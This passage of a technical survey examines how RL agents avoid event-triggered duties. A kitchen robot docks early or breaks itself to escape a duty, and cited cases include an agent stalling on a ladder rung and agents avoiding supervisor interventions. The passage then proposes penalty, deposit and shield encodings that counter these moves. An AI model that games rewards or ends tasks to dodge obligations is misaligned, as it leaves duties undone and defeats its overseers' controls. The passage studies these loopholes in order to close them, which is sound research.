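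Alcaraz defines a step as norm avoidant if it fails to comply with a defeated norm and the agent lacks an adequate excuse. He gives two conditions that can excuse it:

- An outside cause defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach one of its goals.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have defeated it.

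As worded, the definition requires both conditions to hold. This would make it unacceptable for a car to drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, since the second condition does not fit that case. In Alcaraz's own test cases, this behaviour is acceptable, so he presumably means that either condition is enough.

The agent also needs to tell whether it caused the exception. It learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the norm's defeat. If it chooses an action when another available action would have made the defeat less likely, it counts as responsible, and it remembers this for the rest of the episode. For example, a robot is responsible for a blocked sink if it dropped a cloth into the drain, but not if it found the sink already blocked.

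### Methods against norm avoidance

Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which gives the agent a strict order of priorities. The agent uses a lower priority only to choose between actions that tie on all the higher ones.

- **Lex** first minimises breaches, then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises the task reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two priorities before the task reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible and then to minimise all non-compliance, including with norms that outside causes defeated.
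- **Lex-O** has the same order as Lex-C, but it excuses non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal.

In the kitchen, all three would make the robot wash the board instead of blocking the drain. If someone else had blocked the sink, Lex would let the robot leave the board dirty even if there were a second sink next door. Lex-C and Lex-O would make the robot use the second sink, as long as it could still reach its goal.

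Alcaraz tested the methods on six small deterministic decision processes and compared them with an agent that only maximised its task reward. When a method ranked two paths equally, he recorded the worse one.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked, and an obstacle blocks the only road | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
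| The same, but a longer route is open | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn too little from a shared pool, which it can do on purpose | do not buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but the agent draws too little because it shares energy with neighbours, which is a second goal | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
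| A tram may speed only if it is late, and it can become late by waiting for more passengers | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a second goal | wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O behaved correctly in all six cases, Lex-C in five, Lex in four and the reward-only agent in one. The ranking depends partly on what counts as correct in the fourth case. Alcaraz concedes that some people may think the agent should share its energy but not buy any, and by that standard only Lex-C gets every case right.

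The comparison with the reward-only agent provides little evidence about norm avoidance. In three of its five failures, that agent broke the norm because it had no reason to use an exception. A better comparison would be an agent that avoids breaches but ignores who caused an exception. The cases also follow directly from the definition, since Alcaraz built them by varying whether the agent defeated the norm, whether a compliant alternative existed and whether the agent had a second goal. Success on them shows that a method implements the definition, but the definition may miss other ways of avoiding a norm.

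Alcaraz writes that no existing method ensures the absence of norm avoidance. His methods judge each agent separately, so two agents could defeat each other's norms. For example, two kitchen robots could block each other's sinks, and neither would count as responsible for its own exception. Chance events are also a problem, because an agent with strict priorities may go to great lengths to avoid a tiny risk of non-compliance. He suggests allowing a margin of tolerance at each priority.

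The methods also depend on how the designer writes the rule. The tram's rule can be a ban on speeding with an exception for late trams, or a ban that applies only to trams that are on time. Both versions forbid the same actions. Under the first, the program records that the tram defeated the ban by dawdling. Under the second, the tram has only avoided the trigger, so the program has no exception to record and all three methods let the tram speed. The methods also don't affect the robot that points its camera at the ceiling, because its duty to clean up spills never came into force and so was never defeated.

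## Ending the episode before the duty falls due

Once the robot has cut chicken, it can no longer avoid triggering the duty to wash the board, but it can still end the episode by docking before the deadline. If there is no penalty for docking before the duty is met, the robot earns 10 points by docking without washing the board and 8 by washing it first.

### When leaving beats washing

Let c be the points the robot loses by discharging the duty, p the penalty for breach, k the number of steps until that penalty is due, and γ the discount factor. Let V be the value of the other work the robot could still do if it stayed. A robot that stays must either wash or accept the penalty, and it chooses whichever loses it less. Staying is therefore worth

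V − min(c, γᵏp)

Ending the episode is worth 0, because nothing after the end counts. The robot leaves whenever

V < min(c, γᵏp)

After the robot serves the meal, V is 0 and c is 2, so this condition holds for every positive penalty. Raising p from 3 to 3,000 makes no difference, because the minimum can't exceed 2.

A robot may also abandon a little remaining work to avoid the duty. Suppose it could make a dessert worth 1 point at step 3. With no penalty for breach, it would make the dessert, leave the board dirty and earn 11. With a penalty of 3, making the dessert earns 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 if the robot then washes the board and 11 − 3 = 8 if it doesn't. Docking right after serving still earns 10, so the penalty makes the robot skip the dessert, and the board stays dirty anyway. If the dessert were worth 3 points, the robot would stay, make it and wash the board, earning 11.

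The work gives the robot a reason to stay and fulfil the duty only if the robot cannot finish the work before its last chance to leave. With a deadline of five steps instead of three, the robot could make the 3-point dessert at step 3 and dock at step 4, earning 13 points with a wash still due. V must therefore be the value of the work remaining at the last step when the robot can leave without a penalty.

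With discounting, there is a third possibility: the robot may stay and let the deadline pass. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 due in 50 steps counts as about 0.5 now. If the robot can only wash now, it leaves when its remaining work is worth less than 0.5 and otherwise stays. Alcaraz avoids this weakening of the penalty by estimating future violations separately from rewards and keeping distant but inevitable violations at full weight. This does not help in the kitchen, because docking makes the violation avoidable. His agent strictly ranks avoiding violations above task reward. Since washing and docking both result in zero violations, it chooses docking, which earns more reward.

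A cost budget has the same gap. If the only cost is 1 for a missed deadline, cooking chicken and docking at once has a cost of 0 and the highest reward, so it is the best policy under any budget, including zero. The constraint therefore has no effect, and its Lagrange multiplier is 0. Limiting the expected cost after every history or every action still permits this policy. The ordered normative restraining bolt would choose it as the target policy and calculate a penalty barely above zero, which is enough to make docking at once better than letting the deadline pass.

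### Four kinds of ending

Docking is only one way for an episode to end, and ending is not always worth 0. If the agent receives a reward of E on ending, it leaves whenever

V − min(c, γᵏp) < E

The designer may control E, the event that ends the episode, or both.

| Ending | Kitchen example | How an agent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen stop | the robot docks | leave before the deadline |
| Death or failure | the robot drives off the counter and breaks | stop penalties that would otherwise continue |
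| Termination after a breach | the program ends the episode when the deadline passes | breach a duty to get out of unrewarding work |
| Time limit | the program stops the simulation at step 100 | trigger duties too late for their deadlines to arrive |

A designer may overlook that breaking the robot also ends the episode. In a Markov decision process, a broken robot and a docked robot both have a future worth 0. Suppose the robot cannot dock before its shift ends, the tap has failed, and it loses 0.5 points per step while a board is overdue. With 20 steps left, staying loses 10 points. Driving off the counter loses nothing unless the designer penalizes damage, and that penalty would have to exceed 10 points to make staying the better choice.

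Standard Q-learning makes the same assumption about what follows an ending. *ReBound* (2026), which concerns learning to drive, gives the usual target for an episode that ends at a collision. With e = 1 on a step that ends the episode and e = 0 on any other step, the target is

y = r + γ(1 − e) max Q(s′, a′)

At a collision, the second term disappears and the target is the reward r for that step. The same happens when the kitchen robot docks, where the target is 0 whether the reward machine is in u₀, where no wash is due, or in u₂, where one is. The target therefore doesn't penalize docking while a wash is due, even though the learner has the information that the duty is pending.

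### Time limits and the value of what follows

Termination is a real end, after which no reward or cost counts, while truncation cuts off a process that would have continued. For example, a simulation of a kitchen that runs all day might stop after 100 steps because the designer wants to start a fresh run. The learner should then keep the second term of the target, since the robot would have gone on working. If the program sets e = 1 at the cut-off, the learner treats the truncation as termination.

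Suppose the cut-off comes just after the robot has served chicken. With e = 1, the target for serving is 10. With e = 0 and no discounting, the target is 10 plus the value of being in the kitchen with a wash due, which includes the loss of 2 points for washing. Treating truncation as termination therefore leaves the loss from a pending duty out of some of the training targets.

If the robot cannot predict the cut-offs and each step has a probability q of being the last, the average target becomes

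r + γ(1 − q) max Q(s′, a′)

The mistake then has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With q = 0.05, a penalty due in 50 steps keeps only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) of the weight it should have.

Setting e correctly is not always enough. If every run starts with no duty pending and stops after 20 steps, a deadline 50 steps away never arrives in training. The learner still estimates the value of what comes after the cut-off, but it has never seen the states near the deadline, so it has no experience to base that estimate on.

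Sometimes the limit is real, for example when the shift ends at step 100 and nothing afterwards counts. Treating the limit as termination is then correct, and a robot that can see the clock will take it into account when planning. It has to wash by step 100 if it cuts chicken at step 97, but if it cuts chicken at step 98, the deadline is step 101, after the episode ends. The robot can then leave that last board dirty without docking early.

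### Rewards that shorten or prolong an episode

The value of staying also depends on the reward the agent gets at each step, apart from any duty. A small negative reward per step makes V negative once no remaining work yields a net positive reward, so the agent has a reason to end the episode. A small positive reward has the opposite effect.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) show how a negative reward can backfire. They wanted an agent in a simulated street scene called Sidewalk to avoid a danger that ended the episode without any penalty. They added a negative reward, meant to work like fear, when what the agent saw resembled stored images of danger. With an older version of the method, which compares single images, the agent received some negative reward all the time. Its episodes lasted an average of 61 steps out of a possible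 150, compared with 115 for an agent without the fear reward.

The researchers conclude that the constant negative reward penalized the agent for staying alive, which made it optimal to head for the fatal state. The figures fit this explanation. The agent lost about 30 points per episode, or roughly 0.5 per step, and would have lost about 73 by surviving to the limit at that rate. Its average reward from the task itself was zero, so it had almost nothing to offset this loss. The evidence is indirect because it comes from episode lengths, which varied considerably between runs.

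Their new version compares short sequences of images, so it penalizes the agent mainly for moving towards the danger. At two of the three sensitivity settings they tested, episodes lasted 129 and 135 steps, longer than without fear. At the least sensitive setting, episodes lasted 108 steps. None of these agents reached the goal reliably either.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the opposite case, from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. An agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from data. It had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ended the game. The learned function already rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and finishing the level would have stopped that reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

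Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change what an agent does if the agent controls the length of the episode. To remove negative rewards from the kitchen, a designer might add 2 points to every step. The robot then gets 0 for washing and 2 for waiting, so it never docks while time remains. If all episodes had the same length, the constant would add the same total to every policy's return and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

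Some programs also end an episode when the agent is doing badly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists accumulating large negative rewards among the less common conditions for ending a run in the CARLA simulator. Such a rule saves training time, but it also limits how much reward an agent can lose. If the kitchen program ended the episode after 5 points of late fees, a robot with three overdue boards and no other work would lose 6 points by washing them but only 5 by doing nothing.

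### Termination as a punishment

Several methods punish a breach by ending the episode. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to turn a constrained MDP into an ordinary one. The agent receives its usual rewards while its total cost so far stays within the budget. Once the total exceeds the budget, the agent moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives a fixed termination reward rₑ instead.

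Sun and colleagues state that if rₑ is low enough, the optimal policy is the same as in the original constrained MDP. This condition is essential. If the program ends the kitchen episode when the deadline passes and applies rₑ once, letting the deadline pass earns 10 + rₑ and washing earns 8, so rₑ must be below −2 for washing to be the better choice. With rₑ = 0, the robot loses nothing when the episode ends, because it had no work left. With rₑ below −2, the method amounts to an ordinary penalty of more than 2.

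In general, termination deters a breach only if the future reward the agent loses, V − E, exceeds the c points it saves by not complying. The method also does not prevent early docking, because the best policy for the original constrained MDP in the kitchen is to cook chicken and dock at once, and any equivalent process has the same best policy.

The advantage of early termination is efficiency, because the agent wastes no time exploring forbidden states. For a special class of deterministic processes in which forbidden states cannot be left, Sun and colleagues show that the worst-case loss of reward during learning can shrink by a factor of at least

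|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

|S| is the number of states and |S_c| is the number of forbidden states. If 50 of 100 states are forbidden, the factor is about 2.

They argue that an agent does not need to learn how to proceed after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. This argument excludes contrary-to-duty obligations, such as disinfecting the board after a missed deadline.

Ending every episode at the first violation can also leave the agent with too little experience. Sun and colleagues found that agents then visit only a small part of the environment, and they added a recurrent network to help the policy generalise. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) report in *CaT* that early termination failed on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, where it earned a reward of 0.

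Chane-Sane and colleagues replace guaranteed termination with a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. The episode continues after a violation, but the learner multiplies the current and later rewards by 1 − δ, so the robot can learn to recover. For constraints that must never be violated, such as a ban on the robot's knees hitting the ground, δ can reach 1. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, this method earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the joint torque limits 0.5% of the time. A competing method that used penalties earned 593 and exceeded them 8% of the time.

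The method assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise shrinking future rewards could help the agent. It also becomes less effective as fewer rewards remain. In the ten-meal day, if δ = 0.05 and the program records each neglected board before the next meal starts, neglecting a board saves 2 points and loses 5% of the value of the remaining meals. Washing is therefore worthwhile only while that value is above 40. Working backwards from the last meal shows that the best policy is to wash the first five boards and neglect the last five. With δ = 0.25, the best policy is to neglect only the last board, and this is true even with δ = 1, because no meals follow it.

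Ending the episode is a natural punishment for a walking robot that must maintain a speed, because the robot always has more reward to earn. An event-triggered duty often falls due after the rewarded work is done, when ending the episode takes away little reward.

### Termination with costs added

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of six tasks based on the video game Doom, combines termination with costs. It tests agents that see only the images on the screen. In the ordinary setting, an agent has a cost budget for each episode. In the hard setting, the first violation either ends the episode, with rewards withheld and a large cost added, or has severe consequences within the game. In Armament Burden, for example, an agent that picks up too many weapons loses them all.

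The researchers tested plain PPO, which ignores costs, and PPOLag, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to keep costs within the budget. Their average rewards on the easiest level were:

| Task | PPO, ordinary | PPO, hard | PPOLag, ordinary | PPOLag, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden: deliver weapons without overloading | 9.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture: collect items without touching lava | 51.6 | 15.5 | 42.4 | 1.2 |
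| Remedy Rush: collect health items and avoid poison | 50.8 | 18.1 | 36.4 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage: hit enemies but not bystanders | 78.6 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 0.2 |
| Precipice Plunge: climb down a cave without falling | 243.4 | 38.4 | 147.2 | 194.4 |
| Detonator's Dilemma: explode barrels without hurting anyone | 29.7 | 3.7 | 21.5 | 0.03 |

The added costs made PPOLag so cautious that it earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks. A third method, which subtracts costs from rewards, also earned close to zero on four tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploring when any mistake has a prohibitive cost. These agents avoided penalties by doing very little rather than by dying. Bans can produce the same inactivity.

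The PPO results show what termination did without a cost signal. In Precipice Plunge, PPO jumped, took fall damage and ended its episode with 38 points, although PPOLag showed that a careful climber could earn 194. The future it lost was clearly worth having, but PPO did not learn to keep it. An agent can only be deterred by the loss of a future that it has learned to expect. (The 38 points for the first leap also suggest that "withheld" refers to later rewards, not to those already earned.)

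In Armament Burden, PPO did learn to avoid heavy weapons without any cost signal. Exceeding the limit destroyed the weapons the agent was about to deliver, so it could experience both outcomes within one episode.

Ending episodes early can also teach an agent to avoid finishing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a spacecraft with a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop if it descended too fast near the ground. An older method, which learns only to avoid such interventions, kept the craft away from the ground because that was the safest behaviour and landing earned no reward. The paper's own method also rewards the agent for staying close to an earlier, imperfect policy that contained some information about landing, and it completed the task.

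### Ghosts, pellets and a deadline in points

The Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues tests an event-triggered duty whose deadline the agent can influence. Their maze contains 55 pellets, two ghosts and two special pellets that make ghosts edible. Pac-Man earns 10 points per pellet, 200 per ghost and 500 for eating all the pellets, and loses 1 point per step. If a ghost catches him, he loses 500 points and the game. The highest possible score is 1,795.

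The researchers combined four norms into six sets:

- a ban on eating ghosts;
- a permission to eat the blue ghost, as an exception to the ban;
- a duty, triggered at the start of the game, to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100;
- a duty to skip a turn after eating a ghost.

The duty to eat a ghost conflicts with the ban and outranks it. An agent that obeys the ranking eats one ghost early and then eats no more.

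Finding suitable penalties was part of the study. The exact calculation that Neufeld and colleagues had used for the merchant would not have been feasible in this maze, so they searched by trial. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each and let every agent play 1,000 games. They then rated each combination by the formula

ζ = average score / highest possible score + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (compliance with norm i)

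Compliance is 1 minus the ratio of breaches to the maximum possible number, w(i) is the rank of norm i, and the researchers set b to 10. With the duty at rank 2 and the ban at rank 1, one percentage point of compliance with the duty counts as much as 10 points of compliance with the ban. A larger b brings the weighting closer to a strict ranking. In tests on the set with the blue-ghost exception, raising b made the agents comply slightly more with the duty and much less with the ban.

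For the final test, they trained 20 agents for each combination of norms and algorithm, and each agent played 10,000 games. The agents saw the game as 83 numbers, along with the states of the automata that track the norms. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for DQN and the second is for PPO.

| Norms in training | Games in which the duty was breached | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
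|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% / 73% | 3.7 / 3.6 | 84% / 85% | 1,490 / 1,498 |
| Ban | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% | 869 / 839 |
| Ban, blue ghost allowed | – | 0.05 / 0.02 | 90% / 88% | 1,214 / 963 |
| Duty | 12% / 6% | – | 82% / 83% | 1,438 / 1,441 |
| Duty and ban | 41% / 4% | 0.09 / 1.03 | 18% / 82% | 44 / 909 |
| Duty and ban, blue ghost allowed | 17% / 5% | 0.21 / 0.40 | 89% / 86% | 1,223 / 1,194 |
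| Duty, ban and skipped turn | 12% / 3% | 0.86 / 1.10 | 77% / 90% | 856 / 1,030 |

The penalties worked well for the ban, whereas two earlier methods for neural-network agents had left 0.06 and 0.19 breaches per game. When the rule made an exception for the blue ghost, the PPO agents ate far fewer blue ghosts than they were allowed to. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the numbers it received to tell the ghosts apart.

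PPO also resolved the conflict between the duty and the ban as intended, eating about one ghost per game, but DQN did not.

### Games in which the duty never fell due

With both the duty and the ban, the DQN agents neither fulfilled nor breached the duty in at least half of their games. This share rises to about 51% after accounting for the few games in which they ate a second ghost, or ate one only after breaching the duty. Neufeld and colleagues do not report the share, so it is inferred here from their published averages.

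The most direct explanation is that these games ended before the score reached 100, so the deadline never arrived, as on *chicken, serve, dock*. The rating formula used in the search would count such a game as fully complying with the duty.

This explanation depends on how the program labels the deadline. The paper describes it only in words, as the moment when Pac-Man reaches a score of 100, which presumably means 100 or more. If the label were true only at exactly 100, an agent could pass 100 without triggering it. An agent that eats a pellet on every step gains 9 points per step, so its score would go from 99 to 108. Some of the undecided games could then have continued well past the deadline.

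If the label means 100 or more, at least one game in ten must have ended with neither a win nor a death. If every game that the agents did not win had ended in death, each undecided game would have scored below −400, because Pac-Man had fewer than 100 points before losing 500. Even with the best possible scores in all the other games, the overall average would then be about −6, but the reported average is 44. A time limit would explain why some games ended without a win or a death, although the paper does not mention one.

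The DQN agents might therefore have learned to stay below 100 points until the game stopped. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on the penalties. Let r be the penalty for each forbidden ghost and p the penalty for breaching the duty. Without discounting, the PPO agents' behaviour was worth about 909 − 1.03r − 0.04p per game, and the DQN agents' behaviour about 44 − 0.09r − 0.41p. The DQN behaviour was better only if

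r > 921 + 0.39p

The search allowed penalties that large. If the penalty for the higher-ranked duty was at least as large as the penalty for the ban, r would have to exceed about 1,520.

Failed training is a more likely explanation. The researchers chose the penalties for this pair of norms using PPO and then reused them for DQN. DQN had already done much worse than PPO on the pair in preliminary tests with hand-set penalties. It also failed on this conflict when it learned from images.

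Two comparisons also count against a learned escape. The PPO agents could have stayed below 100 points too, but they won 82% of their games, and a win normally takes the score far past 100. The DQN agents with the additional duty to skip a turn also had that option, but they won 77% of their games and ate 0.86 ghosts per game. If staying below 100 points had been an attractive strategy, adding a duty that applies only after eating a ghost should not have made it less attractive. However, the penalties differed between the two sets of DQN agents, so the second comparison isn't conclusive.

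The number of points at the end of each game and the reason it ended would settle the question. Even if the DQN agents simply failed to learn, the missing penalty may have made matters worse, because a game that stopped below 100 points gave them no signal that they had neglected the duty.

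## Encodings that charge for unfinished duties

A robot that docks before the deadline never receives a penalty imposed then. The designer can fix this by penalizing the robot if it docks with the duty unfinished, deducting the points in advance when it cuts the chicken, or preventing it from leaving until it finishes the duty. Under any of these encodings, the robot should also gain nothing by touching chicken again, and the chicken meal should still be worth cooking.

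### Settlement at termination

Under settlement at termination, the agent loses S points for every duty still pending when the episode ends. The kitchen machine needs one more rule for this, which sets the duty reward to −S if the robot docks while the machine is in u₃, u₂ or u₁.

As before, washing loses the robot c points, a penalty of p is due in k steps, and the remaining work is worth V. At its last chance to leave, the robot can expect:

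- V − c if it stays and washes the board
- V − γᵏp if it stays and lets the deadline pass
- −S if it leaves

Washing is therefore best when

S > c − V and γᵏp > c

The condition on S keeps the robot from escaping early, and the condition on p makes washing better than missing the deadline. In the kitchen example, c is 2 and V is 0 once the meal is out, so S and p must both exceed 2, ignoring discounting. A large value of one does not make up for a small value of the other, because the robot avoids washing in whichever way loses less reward.

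| S | p | Wash and dock | Let the deadline pass | Dock at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 | −90 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 9 | −90 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

If the designer sets S and p to the same value, one breach formula covers both, with docking added to the deadline:

eventually (chicken and (not wash until (ring or dock)))

This is true on *chicken, serve, dock*, where the earlier breach formula was false, and it remains false if the robot washes before docking.

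The penalty has to apply to each unfinished duty separately. A robot that docks with ten dirty boards avoids losing 20 points for washing them, so a single 5-point penalty for the whole episode would not stop it from leaving them dirty.

Under settlement, the robot has no reason to touch chicken again, because another touch and wash would lower its score by 3 points. The chicken meal also still scores higher than the vegetarian one, 8 to 6.

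### Endings the robot did not choose

A settlement charge S can be too large. Suppose a power outage ends 5% of episodes right after the first cut, before the robot can serve or wash anything. The robot then earns an average of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05S = 7.6 − 0.05S for the chicken meal and 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 for the vegetarian meal. If S exceeds 38, the robot chooses the vegetarian meal, even though it would have washed the board after cutting chicken every time it had the chance.

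Sun and colleagues' guarantee for early termination has no such limit, since it holds for any sufficiently low termination reward. However, their proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, so no episode ends by accident.

The designer could exempt power cuts from settlement. The program would then have to detect why each episode ended, and the robot must be unable to cause a power cut, because otherwise it would unplug itself instead of washing.

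If the program merely truncates a simulation, it should not charge for pending duties. The learner's estimate of rewards after the cutoff already includes the loss from washing, so a settlement charge would count the duty twice.

Sometimes the task really does end, and the robot can predict when. If the shift ends at step 100 and the robot cuts chicken at step 99, it can serve the meal but has no time to wash the board. With S above 4, this last meal earns less than the 6 for a vegetarian meal, so the robot cooks vegetarian. That is sensible if the board would otherwise stay dirty overnight, but too strict if another robot could wash it within the deadline.

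### Deposit and refund

The designer can also take the points before the robot has a chance to leave. The robot loses D points as a deposit when it cuts chicken and gets them back only if it washes the board in time.

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Cook chicken, wash and dock | −D + 10 − 2 + D = 8 |
| Cook chicken and let the deadline pass | 10 − D |
| Cook chicken and dock at once | 10 − D |
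| Cook vegetarian | 6 |

Any deposit above 2 points makes washing the best behaviour, without a penalty at the deadline or a charge for docking. If the robot touches the chicken again and washes again, the second deposit and refund cancel out and the robot loses 3 points. A plain bonus for washing works only between 2 and 3 points, but the deposit has no upper limit as long as the robot can always wash and does not discount later rewards.

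The refund must never exceed the deposits taken. If a machine takes only one deposit when the robot touches chicken twice before washing, it should return only one. A second refund would reward the robot for touching chicken.

Deposits and settlement charges differ when an episode ends in a way the designer did not foresee. A settlement charge applies only to endings the program recognises, so a robot that drives off the counter may avoid it. With a deposit, the program has already deducted the points, and the robot does not get them back. The robot also loses its deposit after a power cut, so the limit of 38 points applies to deposits too unless the program refunds them when the power fails.

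With discounting, the refund does not fully offset the deposit, and the loss grows with the size of the deposit. With γ = 0.9 and a refund one step later, the refund is worth only 0.9D at the time of the deposit, so the robot loses 0.1D. If only the refund is discounted, the chicken meal earns 8 − 0.1D, and the robot prefers the vegetarian meal when D is above 20. If every reward is discounted and the robot serves before it washes, this threshold falls to about 10.4.

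Discounting also affects when the robot washes. With a penalty, it waits until the last permitted step. With a deposit above 2, it gains by washing sooner, because the refund exceeds the loss from washing and the difference shrinks with every step of delay.

The designer can offset the deposit's loss from discounting by adding interest to the refund. If the robot washes j steps after the trigger, the refund is D/γʲ, so a deposit of 20 returns about 24.7 after two steps. The kitchen machine can apply this formula because its state already shows how many steps have passed. In the timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues, a transition's reward does not depend on the clock, so the designer would need a separate transition for each clock reading.

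### Learning that the charge can be avoided

A learner may not find the behaviour that the sums above show is best. Until the robot first washes the board, it gets no refund, so each chicken meal earns 10 − D. If D is above 4, the vegetarian meal looks better, and the robot may stop touching chicken before it discovers that washing returns the points. A deposit between 2 and 4 avoids this problem, and the same range works for S and p.

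*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested a related combination of penalties and credits on language-model agents doing system administration and customer service. A program checked each action against a set of rules, subtracting points for violations and adding points when the agent fulfilled a pending obligation, such as checking a precondition. The program deducted no points in advance to offset this credit, so an agent that could trigger the obligation at will could collect the credit repeatedly.

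Agents that Li and Shi rewarded only for completing the task broke a rule in nearly every episode, while the full method brought violations close to zero. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a real computer system, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Both kinds of agent solved only about one task in ten, so it is hard to tell from this benchmark whether the penalties hinder harder work. Agents given penalties but no reward for the task had zero success in every run.

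The full method also gave agents a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour early in training. These examples matter because the learner compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences between their rewards. If every attempt at the kitchen task left the board dirty, a settlement charge would lower all the scores equally and the robot would learn nothing from it. Li and Shi found that training was unreliable without the credit and the examples, but they removed both together, so the result does not show how much the credit contributed.

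They also advise designers to penalize only acts, never omissions, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Settlement fits this advice better than a deadline penalty, since docking with a dirty board is an act.

### Potential-based rewards and the final balance

A deposit resembles the potential-based rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) of Ng and colleagues, with a potential of −D while a wash is due and 0 otherwise. They prove that such rewards subtract the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state s, so the best action stays the same. In tasks that end, this result relies on the potential being 0 at the end. A deposit has to break that condition by keeping the potential at −D if the task ends with a wash still due.

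Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the payments over an episode of N steps. The potential of each state along the way enters the sum once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), but they can determine the final state s_N. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with the shaping rewards added it compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential of every final state to zero restores the original optimal policy. Grześ requires this even when the program cuts a run off after a fixed number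 of steps.

In the kitchen example without discounting, if the final potential is zero, docking cancels the earlier penalty of D, so the robot still receives a total reward of 10 when it leaves the board dirty. If the potential stays at −D when the robot docks with a wash due, the total is 10 − D. An unfinished duty therefore lowers the agent's total reward only if the potential remains negative when the episode ends.

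The balance must also depend on how the agent leaves. If the final potential were −D after every episode, all four behaviours would lose D and their ranking would not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition that the final term must not depend on the agent's actions if optimal policies are to stay the same. A designer who wants to enforce a duty has to violate that condition.

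*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also violates the requirement that the final potential be zero, but to help the agent learn faster. It points out that if the only reward is for reaching a goal, a final potential of zero gives all failed attempts the same return. Its method therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, but gives up the guarantee of an unchanged policy.

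The potential-based version already compensates for discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a deposit of D = 20, the robot receives −18 for cutting chicken, 2 on each later step that leaves the wash pending, and 20 for washing. If it cuts the chicken, serves and then washes, the discounted sum is −18 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 20 = 0, so even a large deposit does not push the robot towards vegetarian meals.

The discount factor used to calculate these rewards and penalties has to match the agent's. For example, an agent that does not discount could touch chicken, wait two steps and then wash, collecting −18 + 2 + 2 + 20 = 6 points. It loses 3 points by touching and washing, so each round earns a net 3 points and gives the agent a new reason to keep triggering the duty.

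The interest must also stop at the deadline. If the robot never washed but kept receiving 2 points per step forever, their discounted value would cancel the 18 points it lost. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general reason: when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the episode lengthens. A balance that the agent can carry indefinitely therefore does not affect its choices.

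### Disabling the dock

The designer can block an early exit instead of penalizing it, using an action filter like that of Quint and colleagues. Raman and colleagues use a supervisor that tracks an automaton and disables any action that would lead to the automaton's violation state. Q-learning then chooses among the remaining actions.

Their experiment included an event-triggered duty. An agent in a small grid had to collect three items in order, but it could accidentally drop the first item while carrying all three. If it did, it had to drop the other two immediately and pick up all three again in order. After 500,000 training episodes, the agent completed the task optimally every time when random exploration was switched off.

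In the kitchen example, the supervisor would disable docking while a wash is due, but the robot could still wait for the deadline to pass and then dock with 10 points. The designer also needs either a penalty of more than 2 points for missing the deadline or a rule that disables everything except washing on the last permitted step. The robot then washes and earns 8 points. It gains nothing by touching chicken again, and the chicken meal still scores higher than the vegetarian one.

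*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a shield as also replacing the forbidden action with a permitted one. The choice of replacement matters for duties, because if the robot tries to dock and the shield makes it wait, the board is still dirty.

A supervisor that blocks actions can leave the agent with none to take. If the tap fails, the robot cannot wash on the last step allowed for washing, and the supervisor blocks everything else. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a non-blocking shield as one that permits at least one action at the start and permits only actions after which at least one action is again permitted.

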